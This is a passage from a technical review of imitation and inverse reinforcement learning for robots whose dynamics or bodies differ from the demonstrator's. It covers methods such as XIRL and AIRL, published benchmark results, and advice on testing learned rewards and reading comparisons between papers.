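| The engineer thinks moving succeeds 60% of the time in the second environment, not 50% | 0 | −0.41 | 1.05 | 1.45 | 57.0% |
| The second expert has temperature 2, not 1 | 0 | −4.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 16.0% |
| The second expert prefers A to B | 0 | −18 | 3 | 21 | 0.03% |

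An error in the temperature is harmless if it is the same for all demonstrators, because it only rescales the reward, but errors that differ between demonstrators can distort it. In the third row, solving the equations fits the reward to the second expert's extra randomness. An agent that maximizes this reward in the third environment stays in A and tries to leave B, although B is the better state. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to a wrongly assumed temperature, with an extra error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal under the assumed model. The Bayesian method could in principle infer a separate temperature for each demonstrator.

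If the demonstrators have different goals, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's theorem allows two outcomes: either no shared reward exists, or exactly one does, up to a constant. The last row shows that a shared reward can exist even when the demonstrators disagree. It assigns 21 to leaving B, which matches no demonstrator's goal. The equations can still reveal some disagreements, because there are $|S||A|$ of them and they determine only $2|S|-1$ quantities. In the A/B example, that leaves one condition: the log-odds of moving, added over the two states, must be the same in both environments. A second expert who found moving tiring would violate it, but one who prefers A wouldn't. With 18 states and 5 actions there are 55 conditions, so disagreement is much more likely to be detected.

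A demonstrator in a third environment provides a stronger check. If all three experts shared the true reward, the third would move from A about 62 per cent of the time. Under the rewards in the last two rows, it would do so 16 per cent of the time and almost never, respectively. The engineer can fit the reward to two environments, predict the behaviour in the third, and check whether the observed behaviour differs from the prediction by more than sampling noise. If it does, Ovinnikov and colleagues' penalty may recover the part of the goal that the demonstrators share, provided that each has enough data to be treated separately.

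It is simpler to avoid the problem by asking the same person to demonstrate in every environment, as the active methods do. Rolland and colleagues point out that recordings of one expert adapting to a changing environment would also work. The person's goals then probably stay the same, though their temperature may change. A driver in an unfamiliar car makes more mistakes at first, so the early recordings from each new environment are worth discarding.

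## Learning from a demonstrator with a different body or different abilities

The methods for combining several environments don't apply when the demonstrator and the learner have different states and actions, as a human hand and a two-finger gripper do. An engineer can't use occupancies or the dynamics distance to compare two such agents directly. They first need a correspondence, a rule that matches situations of one agent to equivalent situations of the other.

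Most correspondences consist of two maps, $\phi_E$ and $\phi_L$, from the expert's and the learner's states into a common space. In that space, the learner can match occupancies as it would in a shared state space, or maximize a reward $r(\phi_L(s))$. The common space has to keep whatever the true reward depends on and leave out whatever is specific to one body. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting five pens into a cup. A human hand is likely to scoop up all five at once, while a gripper may have to carry them one at a time. If the common space includes finger positions, the gripper can't match the hand. If it includes only the number of pens in the cup, both can do the task, but no reward on this space can penalize breaking a pen.

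Sometimes the demonstrator can use the learner's body instead. *Learning from Observation* describes a person moving a robot's arm by hand while the robot records its own joint angles and torques. This removes the need for a correspondence, but it takes an operator's time and doesn't use existing videos.

### Finding a correspondence

The most direct method is to have people pair the demonstrator's states with the learner's, as in RLV (Reinforcement Learning with Videos), by Karl Schmeckpeper and colleagues. People match frames of a human video to robot states that show the same situation, and the algorithm uses these pairs to infer what actions the robot would have needed.

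Abhishek Gupta and co-workers replaced the labels with timing. Two robots with different bodies first learn the same practice tasks, and the method pairs the states they are in at the same point in the task. Networks then learn to map both states of a pair to nearby points, and to reconstruct each state from its point so that the map can't send every state to the same point. The pairing fails if the robots do the task in different ways. Halfway through the hand's single trip with the pens, the cup is still empty, but halfway through the gripper's five trips, it holds two pens. Pairing these two moments teaches the networks to treat an empty cup and a cup with two pens as the same situation.

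Kuno Kim and co-workers' domain adaptive imitation learning needs no pairs. It uses demonstrations by both agents of some tasks that both can do, and learns a map $f$ from the learner's states to the expert's and a map $g$ from the expert's actions to the learner's. The learner's policy is then

$$\pi_L(s)=g\big(\pi_E(f(s))\big),$$

which translates the learner's situation, looks up the expert's action and translates it back. Training requires the translated transitions to look like the expert's and the combined policy to succeed at the shared tasks. A new task that only the expert has demonstrated can then carry over through the same maps. But each learner step has to correspond to an expert step, which isn't possible for one trip with five pens and five trips with one. The method also transfers a policy and leaves no reward behind.

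A fourth approach, by Arnaud Fickinger and co-workers, compares only distances within each agent's own space. Let $d_E$ measure distances between the expert's states and $d_L$ distances between the learner's. The Gromov–Wasserstein objective is

$$\min_u\;\sum_{x,x'}\sum_{y,y'}\big|d_E(x,x')-d_L(y,y')\big|^2\,u(x,y)\,u(x',y'),$$

where $u(x,y)$ is the share of visits that the method assigns jointly to the expert's state $x$ and the learner's state $y$. The objective is zero if the learner's visits have the same shape as the expert's, even if the two spaces have no coordinate in common.

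Comparing shape alone can't distinguish mirror images. Suppose the expert starts at a door and spends most of its time at a target one metre to the right. A learner that goes one metre to the left in its own corridor produces the same distances, so both directions score zero. Units matter too, because measuring the same corridor in centimetres makes the distances a hundred times as large. According to *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024), the method is restricted to low-dimensional states, which rules out video.

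If the task is about objects, the engineer can describe the objects and leave out the bodies. A door's angle, for example, is measured the same way whoever opens the door. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) lists predicting object motion among the current strategies for transfer between robots, along with shared action spaces, edited images and training data from more bodies. Describing only the objects works less well if the body is part of the task, as when a robot hands a person a knife.

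The last option is to learn a measure of task progress, as XIRL does from video. Two agents can both be half finished with a task even if they take different routes.

### XIRL, step by step

XIRL starts from videos of several agents that all complete the same task. It needs neither actions nor labels that identify the bodies.

1. An image network, pretrained on photographs, turns each video frame into 32 numbers, its embedding. In the steps below, $v_i^t$ is the embedding of frame $t$ of video $i$.
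2. The program picks a frame $v_i^t$ and finds its soft nearest neighbour in another video $j$, a weighted average of that video's embeddings in which closer ones count for more:
$$\tilde v=\sum_k\alpha_k v_j^k,\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{e^{-\|v_i^t-v_j^k\|^2}}{\sum_l e^{-\|v_i^t-v_j^l\|^2}}.$$
3. It goes back the other way, computes weights $\beta_k$ for the frames of video $i$ by their closeness to $\tilde v$, and takes the expected frame number $\mu=\sum_k\beta_k k$.
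4. The network trains to minimize $(\mu-t)^2$, so that the cycle ends where it started. This is temporal cycle-consistency.
5. After training, the program freezes the network $\phi$ and averages the embeddings of the last frames of all videos. The average is the goal embedding $g$.
6. A learner with any body trains by reinforcement learning on the reward
$$r(s)=-\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\|\phi(s)-g\|^2,$$
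where $\kappa$ is the average distance from a video's first frame to the goal.

Suppose each frame's embedding is a single number. A fast agent's video has three frames, with embeddings 0, 2 and 4, and a slow agent's has five, with embeddings 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The fast agent's middle frame has a soft nearest neighbour of 2, and the cycle returns exactly to that frame. The cycle from the last frame returns to position 2.94 instead of 3, a loss of 0.003. If the network instead gave all the slow agent's frames the embedding 2, every cycle would end at the middle frame, and the average loss would be 0.67. To keep the loss low, the network has to encode something that changes in the same order in both videos.

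However, the loss doesn't force the network to discard information about the body. Suppose the embedding has a second number that is always 0 for one agent and 10 for the other. This adds 100 to every squared distance between their videos but cancels out of all the weights. The learner's reward then includes a constant penalty at each step, which is harmless in the simulated test below because episodes there have a fixed length. If episodes can end early, a larger penalty gives the learner more incentive to end them by failing.

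### The test on an unseen body

Zakka and colleagues built a benchmark called X-MAGICAL, in which an agent on a flat surface has to push three blocks into a target zone. The agent has one of four bodies: a short, medium or long stick, or a round gripper with two arms. The long stick can sweep up all the blocks at once, while the short stick and the gripper often have to move them one at a time. The successful demonstrations, 1,000 for each body, averaged 48 steps for the long stick, 60 for the medium stick, 82 for the short stick and 111 for the gripper.

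In the main experiment, they trained the network on three bodies and then trained the fourth on the resulting reward, for each choice of the fourth. They compared XIRL with these rewards:

- the probability, from a classifier, that a frame is the last one of a successful video;
- Gupta and co-workers' time-aligned method;
- a time-contrastive network, which pulls together embeddings of neighbouring frames within one video.

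XIRL's learners improved faster than all of these, over five runs for each body. They also learned at least as fast as learners trained on the true reward, which is the fraction of blocks in the zone. A learner gets no true reward until the first block arrives, so a denser reward can speed up learning without describing the task more accurately.

The evidence has several limits. Zakka and colleagues report learning curves but no table of final success rates. The reward came from images, but the policy received the exact positions of the agent and the blocks, so it didn't have to work from video. All four bodies appeared in the same scene from the same camera. When the medium stick is the unseen body, the training videos include a shorter and a longer stick, so the test is an interpolation. Leaving out the gripper is a harder test, because the other three bodies are all sticks.

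In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm learned from a reward derived from real videos of people pushing an object. It learned faster than with RLV and did not need the labelled pairs that RLV uses. The RLV results came from the earlier publication, which used a different implementation of the reinforcement learning algorithm.

They also filmed 93 demonstrations in which a hand and various tools, including tongs, tweezers and lobster-claw gloves, moved five pens into one cup and then another. The five-fingered hand took 11 seconds on average, and a pair of clamps took 38. XIRL's reward was low when a tool dropped the pens outside the second cup, and about half its full value when a hand left them in the first. They did not train a robot on this reward.

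### When some of the demonstrations fail

XIRL assumes that every video ends in success. Mattson and colleagues tested what happens when some videos do not. They made the actions of skilled policies for the four X-MAGICAL bodies increasingly random, which gave 200 training videos for each body, spread evenly over the number of blocks pushed in. The medium stick was the unseen body.

On these data, XIRL's learner couldn't move even one block near the zone. The researchers suspect the cycle-consistency step, which matches the last frame of a failed video with the last frame of a successful one. Consistent with this, the reward rose sharply at the end of a failed attempt. The goal embedding did not cause the failure, because the researchers computed it from known goal states.

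They then tried three ways to add human judgement.

- X-RLHF fits a reward directly to comparisons between pairs of videos. The probability that one video is better than another grows with the difference in their total predicted rewards.
- XTriplets trains the embedding on ranked triples of videos and keeps XIRL's goal-distance reward.
- XIRL-Buckets sorts the videos into groups of similar quality and applies cycle-consistency only within each group.

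(The printed loss for X-RLHF contains the same probability in both terms. The second should be the probability of the opposite preference, or the labels would have no effect.)

The table gives two measures of how well each reward ranked 400 unseen videos of the medium stick. Kendall's tau is 1 if the ranking matches the true reward's ranking exactly and −1 if it is the exact reverse.

| Reward | Information about quality | Kendall's tau | Pairs ranked correctly | Learner's result |
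|---|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successful videos only | All videos succeed | 0.78 | 84% | Pushes in all three blocks |
| XIRL, mixed videos | Goal states | 0.61 | 75% | Fails completely |
| Goal classifier | Goal states | 0.61 | 76% | Poor |
| X-RLHF | 5,000 comparisons | 0.80 | 85% | Good |
| XTriplets | Up to 128,000 triples | 0.44 | 67% | Poor |
| XIRL-Buckets | About 600 ratings | 0.52 | 71% | Slightly below X-RLHF |

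X-RLHF and XIRL-Buckets recovered much of the lost performance, but neither matched XIRL trained on successful videos. X-RLHF's learner pushed as many blocks as it could in one go and then stopped, because the learned reward rose little after the second block. XIRL trained on mixed videos had higher ranking accuracy than XIRL-Buckets but still produced a useless policy, so ranking accuracy did not reliably predict policy performance.

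XTriplets may have failed because of its formula. For videos ranked best, middle and worst, the printed formula requires the middle one to be closer to the best than to the worst. That is wrong when the videos have three, one and no blocks in the zone, since one is closer to none than to three. If the program follows the formula, videos with one, two and three blocks end up close together, and the learner gains little reward from the last block. Mattson and colleagues suggest other causes, including the simple distance measure they used.

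The study simulated human feedback using the true reward, so the feedback contained no mistakes. XIRL-Buckets also sorted the videos into 18 grades, probably more than a person could distinguish by eye. A realistic test would use about five grades and include some wrong labels. For someone with a few hundred videos of uneven quality, the easiest first step is probably to remove the obvious failures and run XIRL on the rest. The study comes close to this baseline but doesn't include it.

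### Rewards from human video since 2025

XIRL's reward measures the distance to a goal image, and many later methods similarly predict the number of frames left in a video. Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, argue that this breaks down on everyday footage. If a person pauses to answer the phone, every frame before the pause is counted as further from the goal than it was. The videos also rarely show failures, so a robot that imitates the movements without completing the task can get a high score.

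Their alternative rewards the motion of objects. They take videos of one task, such as opening a microwave, from two large collections filmed with head-mounted cameras. Existing vision models find the relevant objects and follow points on them, and subtracting the background's motion removes the effect of the moving head. A network then learns to predict where the points will be in the next frame. When the robot tries the task, its reward at each step is

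$$r_t=\sum_p\max\big(\cos(\Delta p_t^{\text{pred}},\Delta p_t^{\text{obs}}),\,0\big),$$

which compares the predicted direction of each point with the observed one. A point that moves as predicted earns 1, one that is 60 degrees off earns 0.5, and one that moves backwards earns nothing.

The robot starts with a policy cloned from 10 demonstrations on its own arm. Reinforcement learning then adds small corrections over 100 attempts, which take 60 to 90 minutes. The baseline is VIP, a pretrained model that scores an image by its distance to a goal image. The table gives success rates on a real arm, averaged over three runs with 20 test attempts each.

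| Task | Starting policy | After training on object motion | After training on VIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 45% | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Fold cloth | 45% | 73.3% | 8.3% |
| Wipe counter | 40% | 56.7% | 21.7% |

The robot performed worse after the VIP runs than before them. In one cloth-folding run, it skipped the first corner, moved its hand to where the fold should end and stopped, because the goal image showed the hand there. In a failed microwave attempt, the robot missed the handle and pulled back. VIP still gave it some reward, while the object-motion reward was zero because the door never moved.

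Three runs is a small sample, and the spread between the microwave runs was about 21 points with object motion and 32 with VIP. VIP is also a general model for many tasks, whereas Verghese and Atkeson trained a separate network for each task. But the two failures follow directly from using distance to a picture that includes the robot, so XIRL's reward could fail in the same way.

The object-motion formula also has weaknesses. It uses only directions, so random jitter in the tracked points would receive an average reward of $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, per point unless the program ignores very small movements. The formula does not penalize backward motion, so an agent could in principle collect reward by swinging a door back and forth. Keeping the policy close to the robot's own demonstrations makes this unlikely, but a less constrained learner would need a penalty for undoing progress.

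*GenFlowRL* (2025) also derives a reward from the motion of objects, using five human-hand demonstrations for each of four tasks. On a real arm, the reward rose steadily as the robot followed trajectories aligned with the demonstrations. This is a weaker test than training on the reward, because any score that increases with time would give the same result. *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025) instead rewards a robot hand for tracking predicted human motion. In a grasping and lifting task, this reward worked about as well on three different hands as a detailed hand-written reward that used privileged information. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) trained a reward model on one make of robot arm and found its output informative for a demonstration by another make.

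Human video can also be used without learning a reward. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) trained a model that predicts both future video and robot actions, then added 12 minutes of human video of nine new tasks. Average progress on those tasks improved, although success rates remained moderate. This approach is simpler than reward learning if such a model is available, but it doesn't produce a reward function that an engineer could inspect or reuse on another machine.

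In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 114 reward models for robots and tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The strongest evaluators ranked whole attempts well enough to select good ones, but their step-by-step scores tracked how far into the attempt the robot was more closely than what it had achieved. This matters most when a task requires moving away from the goal for a while, as when a robot withdraws its hand to take a better grip. A score based on distance to the goal image may then fall, while one trained on elapsed time may rise whether or not the withdrawal helps.

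One remedy is to include failures in the training videos. Some methods play successful videos backwards and train the model to give them falling scores, but Liang and colleagues point out that a real setback, such as a dropped cup, doesn't look like a reversed video. Recordings of real failures and recoveries are better, but harder to find in human footage.

### A demonstrator who can do more, or less

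Even with a perfect correspondence, a slow robot can't keep up with a fast one. Filtering by feasibility score can remove the demonstrations that the learner can't follow, but sometimes none are left.

The learner could instead match the demonstration as closely as it can. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) shows how that can go wrong. In its grid, stars are worth 1 and pluses 0.9, and the learner must keep away from certain cells near the stars. Suppose the demonstrator collects ten stars, while the learner can collect either one star or ten pluses. The Euclidean distance from the demonstrator's object counts is 9 for one star and 14.1 for ten pluses. A learner that minimizes this distance collects one star and earns 1, although it could have earned 9. Inferring the reward first doesn't solve this, because a demonstrator who collects only stars gives no evidence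 that pluses are worth anything.

The researchers propose that the demonstrator adapt to the learner. A learner-aware teacher looks for the behaviour with the highest true reward among those the learner can match, and demonstrates it. The table gives the learners' average rewards in ten random grids.

| Learner avoids | Teacher ignores the limits | Teacher adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.99 | 8.00 |
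| Cells near some stars | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| A wider area, including some pluses | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| A still wider area | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| The widest area | 0.00 | 1.30 |

The 7.20 in the second row is nine tenths of 8.00, which is what a learner would earn by collecting pluses instead of stars. Adapting makes no difference when there are no limits.

A teacher that doesn't know the learner's limits can demonstrate, watch what the learner does, and adjust. One version rules out demonstrations that the learner has shown it can't match. Another demonstrates a small improvement on the learner's last behavior, in the direction of the true reward. In simulation, both taught nearly as well as a teacher that knew the limits from the start. Tschiatschek and colleagues define the limits as restrictions on which features the learner may collect, in an environment it shares with the teacher. Different dynamics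 also restrict which feature totals the learner can reach, so the idea should extend to them, but then the teacher can only show what both bodies can do.

The learner may also perceive less than the demonstrator, as when a robot without touch sensors learns from a person. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, give an example with five cells in a row that give rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent must move left or right at every step, and the learner sees only whether the agent is in the middle cell. The best demonstration alternates between the last two cells, for an average reward of 0.75. Alternating between the first two cells looks identical to the learner but earns −0.75. The optimal demonstration is therefore riskier than alternating between the middle cell and the one to its right, which earns 0.25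 and can lead a learner that imitates what it sees to earn −0.25 at worst. Haug and colleagues suggest giving the learner extra features, such as another sensor, chosen to reveal as much as possible of what the true reward depends on.

When the demonstrator is weaker than the learner, matching its states would copy its limits, as in the three-state example. Rewarding progress toward the goal removes some of those limits. In X-MAGICAL, the long stick had only 50 steps per episode, fewer than the average demonstration by any of the other three bodies, so it had to be faster than most of its demonstrators to finish the task. But the learner is still limited by how the demonstrations end. If weak demonstrators always leave one of the three blocks outside the zone, the goal embedding represents two blocks inside, and pushing in the third lowers the reward.

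Comparisons between demonstrations don't fix an end point in this way. If two blocks are better than one, a fitted reward may keep rising at three. Mattson and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners trained on such rewards outperformed the best demonstration. But their own X-RLHF reward hardly rose after two blocks, even though the data included three, so this extrapolation isn't reliable.

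### Whether the goal, the route or neither should carry over

Tschiatschek and colleagues mention a driver who takes the most fuel-efficient route while the autopilot learning from the driver prefers motorways. A variation on this example shows how much recordings of a driver leave open. GPS data show that a driver always takes the back road to a certain village, although there is also a motorway and a road through town. The learner is an electric van, for which the motorway is fastest and the road through town is cheapest, because the van recovers energy when it brakes.

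| Why the driver takes the back road | What should carry over | Route for the van |
|---|---|---|
| It is the cheapest route in a petrol car | The goal, a cheap trip | Through town |
| The driver has a moped, which isn't allowed on the motorway | The goal, a quick trip | Motorway |
| There are parcels to deliver along it | The route | Back road |
| The driver lives in the village and likes the view | Neither | None |

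All four reasons produce the same GPS data. A van that matches the driver's states takes the back road, which is right only if the driver went that way because of the parcels. If the van is instead rewarded for approaching the village quickly, it takes the motorway, which is right only if the driver avoided it because of the moped.

As with the methods for several environments, demonstrations in a second vehicle can separate the first three reasons. In a borrowed electric van, a driver who wants a cheap trip switches to the road through town, one who had a moped switches to the motorway, and one with parcels stays on the back road. Knowing which vehicle the driver had would also help, since it shows which routes were available.

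The last reason is different, because a driver who lives in the village will go there in any vehicle. No recording can show whether the van should go there too, so the engineer has to ask the van's owner.

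## Testing the learned reward and reading published comparisons

The engineer can first test the whole procedure in a simulator where the true reward is known, whichever method produced the learned reward. The test has to show whether a bad result comes from the learned reward, the mismatch in dynamics, or a fault in the training code.

### The test, step by step

1. Fix the learner's environment, including its physics, starting states, episode length and any condition that ends an episode early.
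2. Train a reference policy there on the true reward, with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and number of steps as the later runs. Record the return of a random policy too.
3. Run a standard method such as GAIL or AIRL twice. One run uses the real expert's demonstrations, and the other uses demonstrations by the reference policy, which have no mismatch. Run the new method on the same two sets.
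4. Freeze each learned reward, discard the policy that came with it, and train a fresh policy on the reward alone.
5. Repeat this for a series of mismatches, from none to well beyond the range used in training.

A run without a dynamics mismatch shows whether the standard method works at all. Yang and colleagues gave GAIL and AIRL one expert trajectory, including the actions, and trained them for a million steps in the expert's own environment. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert about 100, GAIL averaged 1.9 across four robots and AIRL averaged 2.8. Someone who had tested them only under changed gravity might have attributed their low scores to the change in gravity.

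The sweep in step 5 can test either the reward learning or a finished reward. To find out how much mismatch the reward learning tolerates, the engineer changes the learner's environment and learns a new reward at each level of mismatch. To find out how much change a finished reward tolerates, the engineer learns the reward once and retrains only the policy at each level, as Ovinnikov and colleagues did when they changed the robots' mass by increasing amounts.

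The size of a physical change is a poor guide to its difficulty. Lyu and colleagues cut the range of an Ant's ankle joints from 40 degrees to 8, their most severe setting, and almost all methods still did quite well. Testing values both above and below normal is therefore worthwhile, as in their benchmark, where gravity and friction range from a tenth of normal to five times normal.

The full test takes 125 training runs, not counting the controls without a mismatch. Each of the five mismatch levels needs five runs for the reference, five for each of the two methods, and five for retraining on each of the two rewards. An engineer with limited computing time could first test no mismatch and the largest plausible mismatch, then test the levels between them only if the results differ.

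### Why the policy from joint training doesn't test the reward

During joint training, the reward changes along with the policy, so the policy can reach the expert's behaviour even if no single version of the reward would have led it there. A policy trained from scratch afterwards uses only the final version. It also starts with random behaviour, in states that the discriminator may not have trained on for thousands of updates.

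Ovinnikov and colleagues' results show how much joint training can hide about a learned reward. Their penalty on features that differ between demonstrators had no significant effect during joint training. They then changed the robots' mass and trained fresh policies on the frozen rewards for a million steps. The table gives the average true return over five runs. The smoothness penalty, which is common, keeps the reward from changing too steeply.

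| Reward | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | 581 | −3 | 78 | 2,046 | 4,452 |
| AIRL with smoothness penalty | 1,194 | 3,388 | 3,383 | 4,389 | 1,789 |
| AIRL with their penalty | 1,880 | 4,163 | 3,335 | 4,478 | 5,108 |
| Expert | 3,168 | 3,565 | 3,120 | 4,341 | 4,774 |

On Walker2d and Hopper, a fresh policy learned almost nothing from the plain AIRL reward. Adding the smoothness penalty fixed most of this, so the paper's own penalty adds much less on these robots than the comparison with plain AIRL suggests. The fresh policies also trained under changed physics, which may explain part of the gap between the joint run and the retraining. Retraining once in the original environment would show how much of the gap comes from the change in physics.

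A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so any reward that is always positive teaches it to stay upright. The reward in LWAIL, Yang and colleagues' method, always lies between 0 and 1. As a control, one extra training run with a constant reward of 1 shows how much of the Hopper score comes from staying upright. HalfCheetah episodes don't end early, so this effect can't explain LWAIL's score of 90 there.

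### Raw returns and normalized scores

I2L, the method of Gangwani and Peng, earned 5,240 on HalfCheetah without a mismatch, which is 70 per cent of the expert's 7,500, and 4,155 at half gravity. Gravity also changes how fast a HalfCheetah can run, whatever the training method, so the ratio of I2L's two returns, 79 per cent, isn't a reliable measure of how much performance it retained. The next table shows what the 4,155 would mean for different values of the best attainable return, taking the random policy's return as zero.

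| Best attainable return at half gravity | I2L's share of it |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 83% |
| 5,850 | 71% |
| 7,500 | 55% |
| 9,000 | 46% |

The second row is a plausible guess because, in later experiments by Gangwani and colleagues, a policy trained on the true reward at half gravity earned 0.78 of the expert's return at normal gravity, and 0.78 of 7,500 is 5,850. If that row is right, I2L lost nothing to the mismatch. But the later experiments used a different training setup, so another row could be correct.

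The same ratio can also exceed 100 per cent. GAIfO earned 3,452 on the Ant without a mismatch and 3,667 when Gangwani and Peng doubled the robot's density, so it would have "retained" 106 per cent.

The normalized score avoids these problems by measuring everything in the learner's environment:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{J_L(\pi)-J_L(\pi_{\text{random}})}{J_L(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_L(\pi_{\text{random}})},$$

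where $J_L$ is the return under $T_L$ and the true reward, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy from step 2. Lyu and colleagues recommend this form and supply the two reference returns for every task in their benchmark. Subtracting the random policy's return matters most when returns are negative. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests on the Reacher arm, imitation alone earned −13.9 and the best policy −7.2, and dividing one by the other gives 193 per cent. If a random policy earned −40, the normalized score would be 80.

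A published score may mislead even when it is normalized. D4RL, a widely used collection of robot data, normalizes returns using two fixed reference returns for each robot, both for the unmodified robot. Yang and colleagues use this scale in their test with noisy actions, where LWAIL's average fell to 46 at the highest noise level. Noise that strong would lower any policy's return, so the 46 understates LWAIL's performance by an unknown amount.

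On the same scale, 100 isn't the demonstrator's score either. The trajectory that Yang and colleagues used for the Ant scored 117, and the one for HalfCheetah scored 88. LWAIL scored about 90 on both robots, which is 77 per cent of the demonstrator's score on the Ant and 102 per cent on HalfCheetah.

A score above 100 usually means that the reference policy needed more training. If the physics makes the task so hard that the reference barely beats a random policy, the denominator is close to zero and the score is mostly noise, so raw returns are more informative.

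### What weakens the published comparisons

Researchers often choose a method's settings using the true reward, which an IRL user doesn't have. Ovinnikov and colleagues tried four strengths of their own penalty and two of the smoothness penalty, and reported the strengths that did best on each robot. If the four strengths were equally good on the Ant, and each average over five runs varied as much as the published spread implies, picking the best of the four would still add about 430 to the reported return. Viano and colleagues chose the opponent's strength in a similar way. Yang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using the same settings for all robots. Another remedy is to choose the settings at some levels of mismatch and report results only at others.

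Most experiments change one physical parameter at a time, as Gangwani and Peng did with gravity, density and joint friction. Real machines usually differ in several ways at once, and changes that a robot can handle separately can together make it fail. For example, a robot whose motors are 30 per cent stronger than walking requires can still walk if it carries 20 per cent more weight, or if its motors are 20 per cent weaker. With both changes, it needs 1.2 times the original force but has only 1.04 times, so it can't walk. Lyu and colleagues note that real-world transfer may combine several kinds of change.

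The rankings are uncertain because they rest on few runs. Ovinnikov and colleagues used five, and Kang and colleagues used three. On the Ant, Ovinnikov and colleagues' penalty beat the smoothness penalty by 686, but the spreads were 935 and 1,583. If these are standard deviations over the five runs, the difference is smaller than its standard error of about 820. A difference of this size would need about 29 runs of each method to reach two standard errors.

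Published comparisons often use baselines that weren't designed for a dynamics mismatch, such as GAIL-S and GAIfO, the main baselines for I2L. An engineer needs to know whether a new method beats the simplest approach that uses the same information. If a rough simulator of the expert's environment exists, that approach is reward transfer.

Almost every research group builds its own tasks. One halves gravity, another shortens the robot's torso and a third disables joints. Returns often aren't comparable across papers even when the robot has the same name. The HalfCheetah expert earned 7,500 in Gangwani and Peng's experiments and 4,341 in those of Ovinnikov and colleagues, so a return of 4,400 would be poor in the first case but better than the expert's in the second.

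### Shared benchmarks and replications

Lyu and colleagues built ODRL, a benchmark of 122 tasks, to address this last problem. Its main comparison covers 24 of the tasks, because running every method on all 122 would take too much computation. Among the methods that can train in both environments, PAR did best on the locomotion tasks. It penalizes source transitions that a model trained in the target environment predicts badly. PAR failed on the hand tasks, where its estimates of future reward often became far too high.

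When the source data came from a fixed log, logs of expert behaviour often led to worse target performance than logs of mediocre behaviour. This may be because an expert's log covers few states, and the target physics pushes the learner out of them. IRL normally uses only expert data, so adding some ordinary driving to the recordings may help the parts of a method that estimate dynamics.

ODRL doesn't test reward learning because its rewards are known, but adapting it would take little work. The unmodified robot would be the expert, and D4RL already has expert recordings for it. The modified robot would be the learner, and the researcher would hide the reward until the final scoring. Even this version wouldn't test transfer to a real robot, because ODRL only transfers policies between simulators.

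Lyu and colleagues gave most methods in their benchmark similar settings and report that this made a negligible difference in preliminary tests. For one method, H2O, they raised a coefficient from the recommended 0.01 to 10 when the source data was logged, because 10 worked better. A paper's recommended settings can therefore be far from the best ones for a new task, and a method that does badly in a shared benchmark may only need retuning.

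X-MAGICAL has been a common test for learning from demonstrators with different bodies. Mattson and colleagues replicated XIRL's original result there using successful videos, so their results with mixed videos can be compared directly with it. The two tests of AIRL's reward on the disabled Ant also agreed when each return is divided by the return of a policy trained on the true reward.

Yang and colleagues couldn't reproduce the results of the LS-IQ method, probably because the software versions differed, and couldn't run the published code for another method, OLLIE, because it contained errors. So they copied both methods' scores from the original publications. In their own tables, LWAIL's Ant score in the noise test, 80.56 with a spread of 13.09, is identical to the score of a competing method, DiffAIL, in the main comparison, where LWAIL has 90.53. One of the entries is probably a copying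 error.

Whether a method appears to work can also depend on the training budget. In Gangwani and Peng's experiments, a state-only GAIL earned 80 per cent of the expert's return on HalfCheetah after five million steps. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, which used different code, GAIL given the expert's actions did no better than a random policy after one million steps. Both used a single expert trajectory and the same dynamics for expert and learner.

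### Symptoms, likely causes and next steps

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The discriminator is almost always right | Its inputs contain something the learner can't change, such as the expert's actions, speeds or transitions | Remove the actions, then the speeds; check whether the learner can match the demonstrations at all |
| The discriminator is at chance from the start, but the learner does badly | Its inputs don't describe the task, or a step that hides the physics has hidden the task too | Train it to separate the expert from a random policy, and add inputs if it can't |
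| The policy hardly moves | The reward is flat or favours standing still, a correction term penalizes every movement, or the reinforcement learning code is faulty | Train on the true reward with the same code; if that policy moves, compare the learned reward of standing still with that of the demonstrations |
| The reward of one state keeps growing | The expert reached the state more often than the learner can | Compute the smallest possible occupancy gap, and match fewer coordinates if it is large |
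| The joint policy is good and a fresh one is bad | The reward only makes sense relative to the policy it trained with | Learn a state-only reward, add a smoothness penalty, and retrain in the original environment first |
| The learned reward is high and the true return is low | The policy has found a loophole, or the reward contains shaping from the expert's dynamics | Watch the highest-scoring episodes; add demonstrations from another environment |
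| The policy only stays upright, or falls on purpose | Episodes end at a fall, and the reward is always positive or always negative | Compare with a constant reward; use episodes of fixed length |
| The learner repeats the expert's accidents | The expert had worse equipment | Train with an opponent that causes the accidents |
| Results vary widely between runs | Adversarial training is unstable | Learn the reward with PPO, and run more seeds |

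Ovinnikov and colleagues also learned rewards with MEIRL, a simpler relative of AIRL, but no policy trained on those rewards got the Ant to move. The same reinforcement learning algorithm produced a walking Ant when it used the AIRL reward with their penalty, so the MEIRL rewards were probably at fault.

### When nobody knows the true reward

A real application has no true reward to score against, but the engineer can test the procedure with an invented one, using two simulators that differ about as much as the real expert's and learner's environments do. The engineer writes down a plausible reward, trains an expert on it in one simulator, hides the reward, and runs the whole procedure with the other simulator as the learner's environment. The engineer should also use this test to choose settings, and should repeat it with several different rewards, since a method may do well only on the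 first one.

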